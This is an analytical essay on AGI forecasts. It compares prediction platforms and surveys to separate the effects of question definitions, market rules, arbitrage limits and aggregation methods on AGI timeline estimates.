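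Waiting for a demonstration can take years. Suppose today's models could already explore Montezuma's Revenge as required, and each year there were a 30% chance of someone showing it publicly. The median wait would be almost two years, even with no uncertainty about what AI can do. A forecast of late 2027 for "weakly general AI" may partly reflect this kind of delay. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gives an earlier median forecast of 14 April 2026. The question was still open when that date passed, about two months after Mollick had counted three of the four tests as met.

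The "general AI" question has some protection against delay. It can resolve without a demonstration if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system could pass, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it could. The official date is then the day when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a committee that met in 2032 could choose a date in 2030. Backdating requires such a description, so it may not be possible if the developers never mention robots.

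The exchanges don't have to wait for tests, but they do depend on what companies choose to announce. In September 2026 the research firm Forrester declared that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* explains that GPT-6 Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Forrester didn't build the model, so its declaration can't resolve a contract that requires OpenAI, or any other company, to announce that it has achieved AGI.

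The first company to claim AGI could attract customers and investors, but the claim could also bring ridicule or closer attention from regulators. For years OpenAI had a more direct motive to declare AGI, and Microsoft had a motive to resist, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A trader on Manifold's 2025 market cited a reported condition that OpenAI must first make $100 billion in profits, and expected OpenAI to hold back a declaration for several years. Another trader replied that the market's criteria required only that OpenAI claim AGI.

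Microsoft and OpenAI ended their AGI agreement in April 2026, according to Value The Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*. This could have raised or lowered the chance of an announcement without any change in AI itself. Polymarket's traders seem to have thought it made little difference to the chance of an announcement in 2026. The contract was at 16% in late April, according to Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, and at 14% on 11 May. So small a fall could be due to the approaching deadline or a handful of trades.

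Kalshi's rules for the any-company contract forbid anyone with material non-public information from trading. This excludes the people best able to forecast an announcement, the company insiders who will decide on it. If traders obey the rule, the price reflects only outsiders' estimates of a decision that a few executives may already have made.

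## Measuring what a change of definition does on one platform

We can measure how far a change of definition moves a forecast by keeping the platform fixed and changing only the criteria. Reading the criteria can show which set is harder to meet, but not the size of the effect on the forecast. On one platform, the scoring, the aggregation and roughly the same crowd stay in place, so most of the difference between the two forecasts should come from the definition. Platforms rarely run this experiment deliberately, so the evidence comes from pairs of similar questions, a set of Manifold markets whose rules changed partway through, and a survey that gave AI researchers different wordings at random.

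### Weak and general AI on Metaculus

The obvious questions to compare are the two main AGI questions on Metaculus, "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and "general AI", with about 1,900. On the latest list, the medians are September 2027 and November 2030, 38 months apart. But the gap depends heavily on which part of the forecasts we compare. The 25% dates are 18 months apart, and the 75% dates are 83 months apart.

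The difference is steadier if we fix a deadline and compare probabilities. For 2028, the forecasts are about 54% for the easier event and 22% for the harder one, a gap of 32 points. For 2030, they are 76% and 42%, a gap of 34 points. For both deadlines, the odds of the easier event are a little over four times the odds of the harder one. The 34-point gap is roughly the chance that, on the first day of 2030, some system has met the easier list of tests and none has met the harder list.

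The gap in months has shrunk. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared the two questions when their medians were April 2026 and January 2031, 57 months apart. The "general AI" median has since moved around but is now within three months of where it was, while the "weakly general AI" median is almost 17 months later. Some of that delay probably happened because nobody had publicly run the remaining tests. If so, the definition effect fell by a year or more without anyone changing their mind about how much harder the second list is.

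### Why the medians don't subtract

Forecasts on Metaculus' question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence seem to imply a smaller gap. When the post appeared, the median was 25.82 months, less than half of the 57 months between the other two medians. On the latest list it is 28.1 months, still about ten months less than the 38 between those medians. The forecasts look inconsistent, particularly since superintelligence should take longer to reach than general AI.

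However, the median wait doesn't have to equal the difference between the median dates, even if the same people answer all three questions and none of them contradicts themselves. Here are three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Weak AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2026 | 2031 | 5 years |
| Ben | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Chloe | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| **Median** | **2027** | **2031** | **2 years** |

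The median dates are four years apart, but the median wait is two years. They differ because each median comes from a different person: Ben for the weak AI date, Ana for the general AI date, and Chloe for the wait. With averages, the gap between the dates always equals the average wait, which here is two years and eight months.

Something similar happens with a single forecast that has a long tail, and we can check roughly whether that accounts for the Metaculus numbers. Suppose the wait between weak AGI and superintelligence doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives. If weak AGI arrives in September 2026, the forecast for the wait gives about a 55% chance of superintelligence in the 40 months left before 2030. If it arrives in the autumn of 2028, about 15 months are left, and the chance is a little over a third. Averaging over the whole forecast for weak AGI gives about a 35% chance of superintelligence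 before 2030, and a median in 2032 or 2033.

The "general AI" question has a 42% chance and a median of November 2030. The question with the suspiciously short wait implies a later date, because its forecast also includes a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 117 months. This order is right if superintelligence is the harder milestone. The calculation is crude, and its assumption could be wrong, since a world that reaches weak AGI early may also progress beyond it quickly. Still, the 28.1-month figure is not good evidence that 38 months overstates the definition effect.

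The older mismatch was much larger, and commenters on the post suggested other explanations:

- The questions may have different forecasters, some of whom don't know that the other questions exist. Only 357 people have answered the question about the wait, about a fifth as many as the main two.
- The endpoints may differ. The post's author found the same definition of strong AI in the question about the wait as in the "general AI" question, despite its title, but couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI starts the clock.
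- People forget to update their forecasts, and someone who revises one question may neglect the other two.

I take the first of these seriously because of a smaller question, listed beside a question on a hard Turing test from Metaculus (2022). It asks how many years will pass between a system passing the "silver" Turing test and the development of AGI. The silver test is only one of the four requirements for weak AGI, so this wait should start no later than the wait that starts at weak AGI. Yet the median from 41 forecasters is 1.33 years, or 16 months. Either this small group is more optimistic or it has an easier AGI in mind. Metaculus could resolve much of this uncertainty by comparing only the people who answered all the questions at about the same time.

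### Turing tests of different strictness

Metaculus also has two questions about demanding Turing tests. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked about the test in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, and 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%. The other question is about a "long, informed, adversarial" test. Its median on the same page was 10 May 2029 and its 75% date was in October 2033, which gives about a 54% chance before 2030 by the straight-line method.

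So forecasts for two versions of a hard Turing test, on the same site and at the same moment, were 31 points apart. (The page is undated and probably at least a year old, but this matters little when comparing two forecasts on it.) The second version is stricter. Its judges are experts in AI, the humans competing against the machine have PhD-level expertise in science or engineering, and each interview lasts at least two hours. It's still surprising that these details would make a 31-point difference. The gap may also exist partly because some of the 525 forecasts are old, or because one question asks for a yes-or-no probability while the other asks for a date.

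On Manifold, we can compare forecasts for a Turing test with forecasts for AGI itself. In early November 2025, two markets listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave a 52% and a 55% chance that an AI would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030. The two markets are nearly identical, so the three-point gap is a useful indication of the noise in Manifold's prices.

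The closest AGI market from that time has a deadline one year earlier. Manifold gave a 15% chance of AGI before 2028 on 29 October and a 26% chance of AGI before 2029 on 30 October. If another year adds another 11 points, the chance of AGI before 2030 would have been about 37%. On that assumption, an AI passing the Turing test was 15 to 18 points more likely than AGI.

Manifold's biggest Turing-test market, *AGI When?*, has about 1,100 traders but is less useful here because its headline is an average year. One trader noticed that the page displayed 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The headline is also unstable. The page displayed 2036 in early 2026, but another copy of it, with about the same number of traders and the same total trading, shows 2046. Comparing this headline with a yearly AGI market could therefore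 give almost any estimate of the definition's effect.

Traders disagree about whether AGI or a passed Turing test will come first. Some think passing a long, adversarial Turing test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so AGI should be less likely than a pass by any given date. Others expect AGI first, because developers train their models not to pose as humans and perhaps nobody will organise the test. One trader sold their shares in *AGI When?* for this reason, expecting a delay of years. Prices in late 2025 fit the first view better.

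### One market before and after a rule change

Two questions on one site can still have different users. Manifold's yearly markets offer a way around this, since their rules changed while people were trading in them. The moderator's note of 2 November 2025 tied them to another market, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*

Manifold's probability of AGI before 2028 hardly changed, from 15% on 29 October to 14% on 4 November, two days after the edit. The market had 271 traders on both dates, and the rounded total of mana traded was also the same. By May 2026 the probability was back at 15%, with 305 traders. The market for 2029 went from 26% in late October to 29% in April.

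On Manifold, the probability of AGI before 2028 fell from about 50% to 15% during 2025. The edit can't have caused this fall, because the market was already at 15% four days earlier.

But a one-point drop doesn't mean that the new rule had a one-point effect. If traders expect a rule change, some of its effect is in the price before it happens. Let *q* be the probability they gave to the change beforehand. The old price was then a mixture of what the market would be worth under the new rule and under the old one, and the jump on the day of the change is only

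jump = (1 − *q*) × (price under the new rule − price under the old rule)

If traders were 80% sure that this rule was coming, a one-point drop would imply a full effect of five points. Displayed prices are rounded, so a move from 15% to 14% could be a drop of anything from almost zero to almost two points. The full effect could then be anywhere from zero to ten points.

Manifold users had plenty of warning, since they had been arguing about the replacement for months. The creator of the yearly markets had deleted their account by about March 2025, and a moderator, who disclosed that they were betting heavily on NO, asked traders whether the markets should follow *AGI When?* instead. Traders objected to the Turing test. The same moderator offered their own market as an alternative, and it became the reference in November.

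The fall in price earlier that year may also include some of the definition effect. When someone asked in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* why the price had dropped, one trader answered that excitement about OpenAI's o3 model had faded, but then noticed that the decline began before the model's release on 16 April. Another trader replied that people had probably realised the creator was gone and expected moderators to be stricter about resolving YES. The timing fits this explanation, since the moderator had announced the creator's departure only about a month before the release. But it's a guess made after the fact, and many other things happened in AI that spring.

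The edit was also a weak test, because it didn't give traders a settled definition. The reference market uses the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that employers would generally prefer to a human for remote jobs. But its description was still a draft, it had only 40 traders, and its creator had told people not to trade yet. The creator had suggested borrowing levels from a Google DeepMind paper but hadn't decided whether AGI would need to be "competent", "expert" or "virtuoso".

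It was also unclear which way the price should move. One trader argued that a drop-in remote worker is a weaker standard than the original description, which mentions learning quickly and learning from experience. Anyone who agreed had a reason to buy, while those who had expected a Turing test might have sold. A small net change could be the result of two larger, opposing reactions.

This design would be better with a control. Over the same week, we could record the yearly probabilities in *AGI When?*, which the edit didn't affect, and subtract any change there from the change in the edited markets. That would remove the effect of general news about AI. To account for traders anticipating the edit, we would also need prices from before the first rumour of it.

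### Random wording in a survey of AI researchers

Random assignment deals with both anticipation and differences between users. If a survey randomly splits its respondents and gives each group a different question, the groups should have similar opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in which separate groups forecast dates under two different definitions. One group of 1,714 forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecast the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility,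 and respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

The group asked about high-level machine intelligence gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the group asked about full automation gave a 50% chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange because the two events are so similar. If occupations are made of tasks, a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't require anyone to have contradicted themselves.

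*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same pattern in another survey, of 352 researchers in 2016.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% | Full automation of labor, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

As with Metaculus, the gap looks different when measured in probability instead of years. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. If the probability of high-level machine intelligence rises in a straight line between its 10% and 50% dates, it reaches about 30% by 2037. That is 20 percentage points higher than the probability of full automation by the same year. The odds are almost four times as high, which is close to the ratio between Metaculus' two AGI questions.

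Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so we know that the questions caused the gap, but not which part of them did. Grace and colleagues list several differences besides the definitions. Only the group forecasting high-level machine intelligence was told to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, the other group had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons could easily make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

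A cleaner experiment in the same survey changed only the question format, not the event. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until the event would be that likely. The other half received fixed years and gave the probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years, so the format alone doubled the forecast wait. Nobody knows which format is more accurate.

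This effect could distort any comparison between a question that asks for a date and one that sets a deadline, including the comparison between the two Turing tests on Metaculus. In the survey, researchers who were given fixed years made later forecasts, whereas on Metaculus the question with the fixed deadline had the higher probability. If Metaculus' forecasters share the researchers' tendency, the difference in format was hiding part of the gap between the two tests, and the 31 points are an underestimate.

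Comparing surveys from different years is a poor substitute for randomising the wording within one survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a milder definition, under which machines need to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Comparing its results with those from 2016 or 2023 would mix the effect of the definition with the effect of several years of news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier even though its definition didn't change.

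The survey's forecasts are now old, and no newer survey seems to repeat the experiment. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still took its survey date for high-level machine intelligence from the 2023 round. It also covers a 2025 expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, but it reports only the panel's results on AI's effects on society and on specific achievements, such as solving a famous mathematical problem. The reanalysis in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the two questions into one forecast for automating all tasks or occupations. That may give a more sensible date, but it removes the difference between the answers, which is what makes the survey useful here.

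### The range of definition effects

Putting these comparisons on one scale gives definition effects from about one point to 34 points.

| Comparison | Probabilities | Gap | Ratio of odds | Main things left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general and general AI before 2030 | 76% and 42% | 34 points | 4.4 | Different forecasters, neglected forecasts |
| Metaculus: two hard Turing tests before 2030 | 85% and 54% | 31 points | 4.8 | Question format, different forecasters |
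| Survey: all tasks and all occupations by 2037 | 30% and 10% | 20 points | 3.9 | Instructions and earlier questions |
| Manifold: Turing test and AGI before 2030 | 52–55% and about 37% | 15–18 points | 1.8–2.1 | Different traders, an extrapolated price |
| Manifold: AGI before 2028, before and after the edit | 15% and 14% | 1 point | 1.1 | Anticipation, news, an unfinished definition |

The size of the definition effect depends on which two definitions are compared, and each row compares a different pair, so it would be a mistake to subtract the middle of this range from a gap between platforms as if it were a typical effect. The survey's 20 points also differ in kind from Metaculus' 34. On Metaculus, the second list is harder to pass, so a consistent forecaster could give both numbers. In the survey, the gap seems to come mostly from how people read and thought about two descriptions of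 nearly the same thing.

The table shows that definitions can produce gaps as large as those between the platforms. Kalshi and Manifold were only 11 points apart for 2028. But the main difference between their two questions is that one depends on a company's announcement and the other on a test of ability, and none of the comparisons in the table covers that change. Manifold could easily make that comparison by running a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2028 alongside its existing market for the same deadline.

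## What questions with identical criteria show

When two platforms ask the same question with the same deadline, any gap between their forecasts is a platform effect. Thousands of such matched questions exist, but most are about elections, sports and prices. Only a few are about AGI, so much of the evidence has to come from other subjects.

### Checking that two questions match

Questions with similar titles can have different resolution criteria. Kalshi and Polymarket both run markets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi uses the reading from Central Park and Polymarket uses the one from LaGuardia Airport, and the two often differ. When Gebele and Matthes (2026) matched markets on ten real-money platforms in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, their software and the person checking its work both missed this difference.

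Gebele and Matthes started with 102,275 events listed up to August 2025. Checking every pair would have taken billions of comparisons, so they narrowed the candidates in stages. They kept only pairs from different platforms that shared a subject category and were open at the same time. For each market, a program selected the 20 candidates with the most similar text. A language model then read the rules of both markets, including the deadline, the source that decides the outcome and any exceptions, and judged whether exactly the same outcomes would resolve both to YES. A person independently labelled 1,000 of these harder cases and rarely disagreed with the model.

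We can do the same work by hand for a single pair. The easiest mistake is to overlook a date. A student planning an undergraduate thesis on matched markets describes such a mistake in the description of the Manifold market *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?* An early chart had a cluster of points where Polymarket and Manifold disagreed wildly, because the student had paired a market on the Federal Reserve's November 2024 meeting with one on its November 2023 meeting.

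The people who decide the outcome have to match too. In the same discussion, a trader pointed out that Polymarket gave a 10% chance that Donald Trump would create a Bitcoin reserve in his first 100 days, while Manifold's users mostly thought he already had. The trader blamed coordinated manipulation of Polymarket's voting system. The student decided to exclude such cases, which is reasonable in a contest between forecasters. But someone studying a gap between AGI markets should consider them, because traders who expect a strange ruling will include it in the price.

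When two platforms have questions with identical criteria, we can subtract one forecast from the other, using forecasts made as close to the same time as possible. Averaging these paired differences over many questions gives a much better estimate of the gap between the platforms than comparing their overall averages, because question difficulty affects both platforms alike.

### Level and accuracy

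Most matched studies compare the platforms' accuracy. A gap between two AGI forecasts means that one platform gives a higher probability than the other, and accuracy rankings don't measure how much higher.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO). Lower is better. Suppose two sites forecast the same 100 questions, of which 50 resolve YES. One site gives every question 60% and the other gives 40%. Both have an average Brier score of 0.26, so they are equally accurate even though their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points.

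Two sites can also have the same average forecast but different accuracy. A site that gives every question 50% scores 0.25. A site that gives 30% to half of the questions and 70% to the rest, with no skill in choosing which, also averages 50% but has a worse score of about 0.29.

To measure level, we average the paired differences, keeping their signs. This doesn't require outcomes, so it works for questions that won't resolve for years. But a higher probability needs to imply the same thing about timing in every question. If one crowd expects new technology sooner than another, it will give higher probabilities to "Will this exist by 2030?" and lower ones to "Will this still be impossible in 2030?", and averaging the differences would hide the disagreement.

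A high correlation between platforms doesn't rule out a difference in level. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* gives a correlation of 88.6% between Polymarket and Kalshi on elections that both cover. The correlation would be 100% even if one exchange were always exactly ten points above the other.

### Why the exchanges' prices stay apart

If the same contract is cheaper on one exchange than on another, a trader can buy Yes on the cheaper exchange and No on the other. With Yes at 40 cents and No at 56, the trader pays 96 cents for a guaranteed dollar. In theory, this arbitrage should push the total cost back up to a dollar, which economists call parity.

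Gebele and Matthes found that about 6% of the events in their data had a logical link to a market on another platform, either because the two were equivalent or one outcome implied the other. They then tracked prices for the 1,000 most heavily traded links, on seven of the ten platforms. After fees and other trading costs, even the most heavily traded combinations typically stayed 2–4% away from parity, so the displayed prices must have been further apart.

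Much of the price difference was consistent, not just noise. Profitable gaps usually persisted because one platform had priced the event higher for most of the time both markets were open.

Arbitrage doesn't remove these gaps because a trader can't cancel a Yes share on one exchange against a No share on another. They have to pay for both and wait until the contracts settle. A gain of four cents on 96 cents is attractive if the contracts settle next week, but on contracts about AGI before 2030, bought in April 2026, it comes to about 1% a year.

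Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always bought the most profitable pair available and held it until settlement. Starting in 2022, this trader would have made 15 trades over 800 days and earned more than 1,200%, assuming the recorded prices were always available. The highest annual returns came mainly from contracts close to settlement, so the trader would have had little reason to buy AGI contracts.

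Gebele and Matthes conclude that the gaps come from the structure of the markets, not from disagreement about events. Market structure explains why a gap can last, but not why prices were initially higher on one exchange. Somebody there must have been willing to pay more. The exchanges have partly different users, since Kalshi mainly serves Americans, and those users may have had different opinions.

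The main example, and the most heavily traded one available, is the 2024 US presidential election, on which people traded over $4 billion across Kalshi and Polymarket. Before election night, the price gap after costs averaged about three cents and sometimes reached seven. However, the two contracts weren't quite identical. Polymarket's depended on the media declaring a winner, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated in January. Traders who saw a small chance that the declared winner would never take office should have paid less on Kalshi, so some of the gap could come from the difference in definitions.

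The study excludes Metaculus and Manifold because their users don't risk real money. Its 2–4% figure is a useful guide to gaps between Kalshi and Polymarket, but it can't be applied to gaps involving Metaculus or Manifold. Nobody can buy a forecast on Metaculus or exchange a share on Manifold for one on Kalshi, so arbitrage doesn't limit how far apart those forecasts can be.

### The 64 questions on both Metaculus and Manifold

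The best comparison of Metaculus and Manifold is a 2023 analysis by a Metaculus employee, covering 64 resolved yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. For each question, the employee averaged each site's Brier score over the period when the question was open on both. The average across questions was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. In several statistical tests, the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance.

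The tests treat the 64 questions as independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine, so one surprising event could have affected many of them at once. The person running the bot also chose questions by personal preference rather than at random, leaning towards Ukraine and topics popular with effective altruists. And because every question had started on Metaculus, the set over-represented subjects that interested that site's users.

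Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions. Some of Manifold's markets probably had fewer than ten trades, and a few went stale. The result is therefore a fair test of which published number was better in practice, but it can't show whether a market is a worse mechanism than a poll. With equal numbers of participants, Manifold might have done as well or better, although there was no obvious pattern linking more forecasts to better relative performance.

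The employee didn't report the average difference between the two platforms' forecasts, but the Brier scores allow a rough estimate of the typical gap. If Metaculus' forecasts were well calibrated and Manifold's departures from them contained no extra information, the difference in Brier scores should equal the average squared gap between the forecasts. That difference was 0.023, and its square root is about 0.15, so the typical gap was around 15 percentage points. If Manifold's traders did know something extra, the gap was larger.

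A few badly mispriced markets could account for most of that figure, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. The figure also doesn't measure direction, so Manifold may have been too high as often as too low. But it suggests gaps of 10 or 20 points between these two sites aren't unusual, even when the questions are identical.

The same data could answer the question about level. If the paired differences vary by about 15 points and the questions are independent, 64 questions would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about four points. The clusters of related questions would make that estimate less precise, but it would still be more useful for understanding an AGI gap than the comparison of Brier scores.

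### Other comparisons of accuracy

*Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, describes a larger project called Brier.fyi, a website that groups equivalent markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and grades them against each other. At launch it had 931 linked markets, less than 1% of the more than 130,000 its predecessor had collected. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, but no platform came first on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports, and Metaculus was best at science.

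That last result may slightly favour Metaculus' AGI forecasts, but it only covers accuracy on questions that have already closed. One donor to the project doubted that short, closed markets could represent long-range questions about AI. The developer agreed that past performance might not be a good guide.

The student's thesis could have given a cleaner comparison between real money and play money. The student planned to collect at least 150 independent pairs from Polymarket and Manifold, take both prices one week before resolution, and compare their log scores, which punish confident mistakes severely. The student would then flip the sign of each paired difference at random, repeating this about 10,000 times. If Polymarket's actual lead was larger than 95% of the leads from the random flips, the student would conclude that Polymarket was more accurate.

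By September 2025 the student hadn't posted a result, and Manifold's traders gave a 55% chance that the test would favour Polymarket. The test might have missed even a real advantage. When one trader simulated it with larger errors on Manifold than on Polymarket, the result was significant only about half the time.

The preliminary data still suggest that a stale price can produce a large gap in level between platforms without any disagreement between the people paying attention. After the student corrected the pairing mistakes, a few markets remained where Polymarket's price moved while Manifold's barely changed. In one, Manifold stayed near 85% when Polymarket was around 10%, a gap of about 75 points. The student attributed these cases to a lack of attention on Manifold.

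Some comparisons use the same scoring method but different questions. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* puts its own play-money market level with Polymarket and Kalshi on Brier score. Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so equal scores on different questions don't show equal skill. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), written by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, covers thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, but its author didn't attempt a full comparison with Manifold and Metaculus because the sites had too few questions in common.

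### Pairs of questions about AGI

Three pairs come close to matching on AGI itself or on a milestone that people often use as a substitute for it.

| Question | Forecasts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi 15% (3 April 2026), Polymarket 16% (late April 2026) | 1 point |
| AI passes the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test before 2030 | Metaculus 85% (30 October 2025), Manifold 52% and 55% (4 November 2025) | 30–33 points |
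| First "general AI" | Metaculus median February 2033 (20 June 2026), Manifold average 2036.4 (spring 2026) | Needs conversion |

For the first pair, the closest thing to a same-day comparison is from late 2025, when The Information reported a range of 11% to 15% for 2026 across both exchanges, so they were at most four points apart. The spring 2026 readings were taken about three weeks apart. The approaching deadline alone should have lowered Polymarket's price by about a point over those weeks, so it was probably around 17% on the day Kalshi's was 15%.

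These gaps are about the size that Gebele and Matthes found, but very few people were setting the prices. By 11 June 2026, Polymarket's contract had attracted 504 traders, according to Struct. The 25 most recent entries in its trading record covered about six days and added up to less than $280, including one sale for 16 cents.

Two accounts appeared in 14 of those 25 entries. One kept selling Yes at 13 cents, and the other kept selling No at 88, which is equivalent to buying Yes at 12. They largely determined the displayed price that week. If either had stopped trading, the percentage could have changed by several points without any news about OpenAI. The agreement between Kalshi and Polymarket is therefore only weak evidence that their wider groups of traders agree.

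### Thirty points on the same Turing test

Among questions with identical criteria, those about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet show the largest gap between forecasts. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules under which a computer must pass the test by 2029, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Three judges conduct a total of 24 hours of interviews by text message. Barnett's question on Metaculus and several markets on Manifold are about this test.

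The 55% on Manifold comes from a market with the same title as the Metaculus question. Metaculus' forecast was about five times as high in odds. This gap is larger than the one between "weakly general AI" and "general AI" on Metaculus, even though both questions are supposed to be about the same event.

The gap between the two forecasts persisted. In April 2025, the page for Manifold's *AGI When?* showed a 58% chance for this Turing test, next to a note that Metaculus had been at about 88% when the market was created. Both forecasts had fallen a few points by the autumn, but the gap was still about 30 points. Manifold's traders could see on the page that Metaculus disagreed, so the gap can't be due simply to their not knowing about its forecast.

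Some of the 30-point gap may still come from the rules. Under the description of Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts. If the foundation never holds one, the market would presumably resolve NO even if an AI were good enough to pass. Metaculus' forecasters may expect a more generous ruling in that case. But this would explain the whole gap only if there were about a 30% chance that Metaculus resolves YES and Manifold resolves NO, which seems high for two questions about the same bet.

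One of the two numbers may also have been a poor summary of its own site's opinion. Metaculus' forecasters gave a different Turing test with stricter rules only about a 54% chance of being passed before 2030, almost the same as Manifold's figure for the Kurzweil–Kapor test. The 85% may have been partly out of date too, since its question opened in 2020.

The 52% price on Manifold's Turing-test market was hard to reconcile with a side market on the same site, which gave a 56% chance that the main price would rise above 80% by the end of 2026. If both prices were right, the main price would have to end up averaging about 16% in the cases where it did not rise above 80%. Traders could believe this if they expected 2026 to almost settle the question. More likely, different people had traded in the two markets, and few had compared them.

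### A copy of the "general AI" question

The Metaculus "general AI" question and Manifold's copy of it seem to be the only pair of questions that are directly about AGI and share a detailed list of criteria. Manifold's average date was 2036 and Metaculus's median date was 2033, so the gap of about three years doesn't necessarily mean that Manifold's traders expected AGI later.

We can estimate the average of the Metaculus forecast from its quartiles, which on 20 June 2026 were March 2029, February 2033 and June 2041. If probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, the first, second and third quarters of the forecast have average dates in 2027, 2031 and 2037. For the whole forecast to average 2036.4, the last quarter would have to average about 2049. This is only eight years after the 75% date, and the forecast has a tail that stretches beyond 2100. If the last quarter averages 2060,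 the overall average is 2039.

Manifold's traders probably expected "general AI" slightly earlier than Metaculus' forecasters did, or at about the same time. The apparent three-year delay came from the two sites displaying different statistics. Manifold's copy of the question also keeps a requirement that Metaculus has dropped. If that requirement had any effect, it should have made Manifold's date later.

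This is weak evidence, since only 23 people had traded on Manifold's copy, but it conflicts with the Turing-test pair, where Metaculus was far more optimistic than Manifold. If Metaculus' users expected AI to progress faster by a fixed amount, both pairs should show that difference. The platform effect seems to vary by question, so we can't subtract the 30-point Turing-test gap from a gap between AGI forecasts.

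### From short questions to a distant one

Most of the evidence from matched questions comes from their last days or weeks, when forecasting is easiest. The student planned to use prices from one week before resolution, and Bell's accuracy scores use forecasts from the day before an election. The median market in Gebele and Matthes' data lasted little more than a day, and those with links to other platforms typically lasted several weeks, whereas a contract on AGI before 2030 lasts for years.

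Markets are much less informative that far ahead. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that a few days after opening, the price of a market resolving in a year carries essentially no information about the outcome. Prices become more accurate with more trading up to about 10,000 mana, although most of the benefit comes from the first 1,000. Manifold's larger AGI markets have had far more trading than that and have been open for a long time, so the result doesn't show that their prices are uninformative. But a platform's good record one week before resolution is little evidence of how accurate its forecasts are three years ahead.

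Trading volume may also matter more for AGI than for ordinary questions. Asterisk's analysis found that markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. AGI contracts last that long. AGI trading on Polymarket had reached about $78,000 by June 2026. The analysis gives medians for four categories of useful markets, and that total was higher than three of them. But it was far below the average for useful markets, about $1 million, which a few very popular markets pull up.

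The causes of a gap may also change with the horizon. On a question about next week's election, a stale price can explain most of the difference, and the result soon shows who was wrong. On AGI, two active crowds can disagree for years because no outcome settles the question in that time. Arbitrage is also weaker over longer periods, so a gap of 2–4% between Kalshi and Polymarket is more likely to understate the gap on distant AGI contracts than to overstate it.

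Differences between the probabilities that platforms give on other long-range technology questions would be better evidence than their accuracy on elections. Measuring these differences doesn't require outcomes, so anyone could compare open questions on Metaculus and Manifold about whether AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Metaculus and Kalshi, whose forecasts for 2030 were about 14 percentage points apart in spring 2026, would first need a question with the same criteria. For example, someone could ask Metaculus' forecasters whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030.

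## How aggregation rules change the date

Part of the gap between two matched questions can come from the rule each site uses to combine its forecasts. Five imaginary forecasters at the start of 2027 illustrate how much the rule matters. Dana and Emil expect AGI soon, Farah expects it in the mid-2030s, Goran expects it much later, and Hana doubts it will ever arrive.

| Forecaster | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 | Before 2060 | Before 2100 | Own median |
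|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 60% | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | Mid-2029 |
| Emil | 50% | 75% | 90% | 98% | 100% | Start of 2030 |
| Farah | 30% | 55% | 70% | 90% | 95% | Start of 2034 |
| Goran | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Start of 2060 |
| Hana | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | None before 2100 |

Each person's probability starts from zero in January 2027 and builds up at a constant rate between the dates shown.

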